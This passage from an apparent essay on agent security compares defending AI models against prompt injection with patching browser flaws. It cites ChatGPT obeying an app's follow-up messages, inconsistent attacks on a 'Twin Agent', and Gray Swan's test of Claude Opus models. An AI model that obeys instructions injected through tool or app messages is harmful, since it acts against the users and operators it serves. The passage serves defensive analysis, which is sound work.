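| The model | ChatGPT obeying an app's follow-up message | Train the model, or separate the apps | Measure how often attacks succeed |

The undocumented fields in ChatGPT's follow-up messages belong with the controller flaws, because OpenAI could have the software reject them.

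Repairs to a model are harder to confirm than repairs to a browser. If a browser attack depends on a missing check, an engineer can usually repeat the attack after adding the check and get a clear result. An attack on a model may fail the second time even if nobody has fixed anything, as the successful attacks on Twin Agent did. A developer who had changed the model between attempts might have wrongly concluded that the change stopped the attacks.

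Training has one advantage over a patch, because it can reduce the success of many kinds of attack at once without anyone identifying a missing check. Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 across Gray Swan's broad test. By contrast, fixing Firefox's dialog message does not fix a flaw in how Firefox copies handles.

Many companies that build agents cannot retrain the model they use, but they can change the software around it, by narrowing the return channel or withdrawing a tool. Browser developers were in a similar position when Microsoft decided to document Windows' odd treatment of thread handles instead of changing it, and they had to add the missing check for special handles themselves. That check had no noticeable effect on browser users, whereas narrowing an agent's channel often means that it completes fewer tasks.
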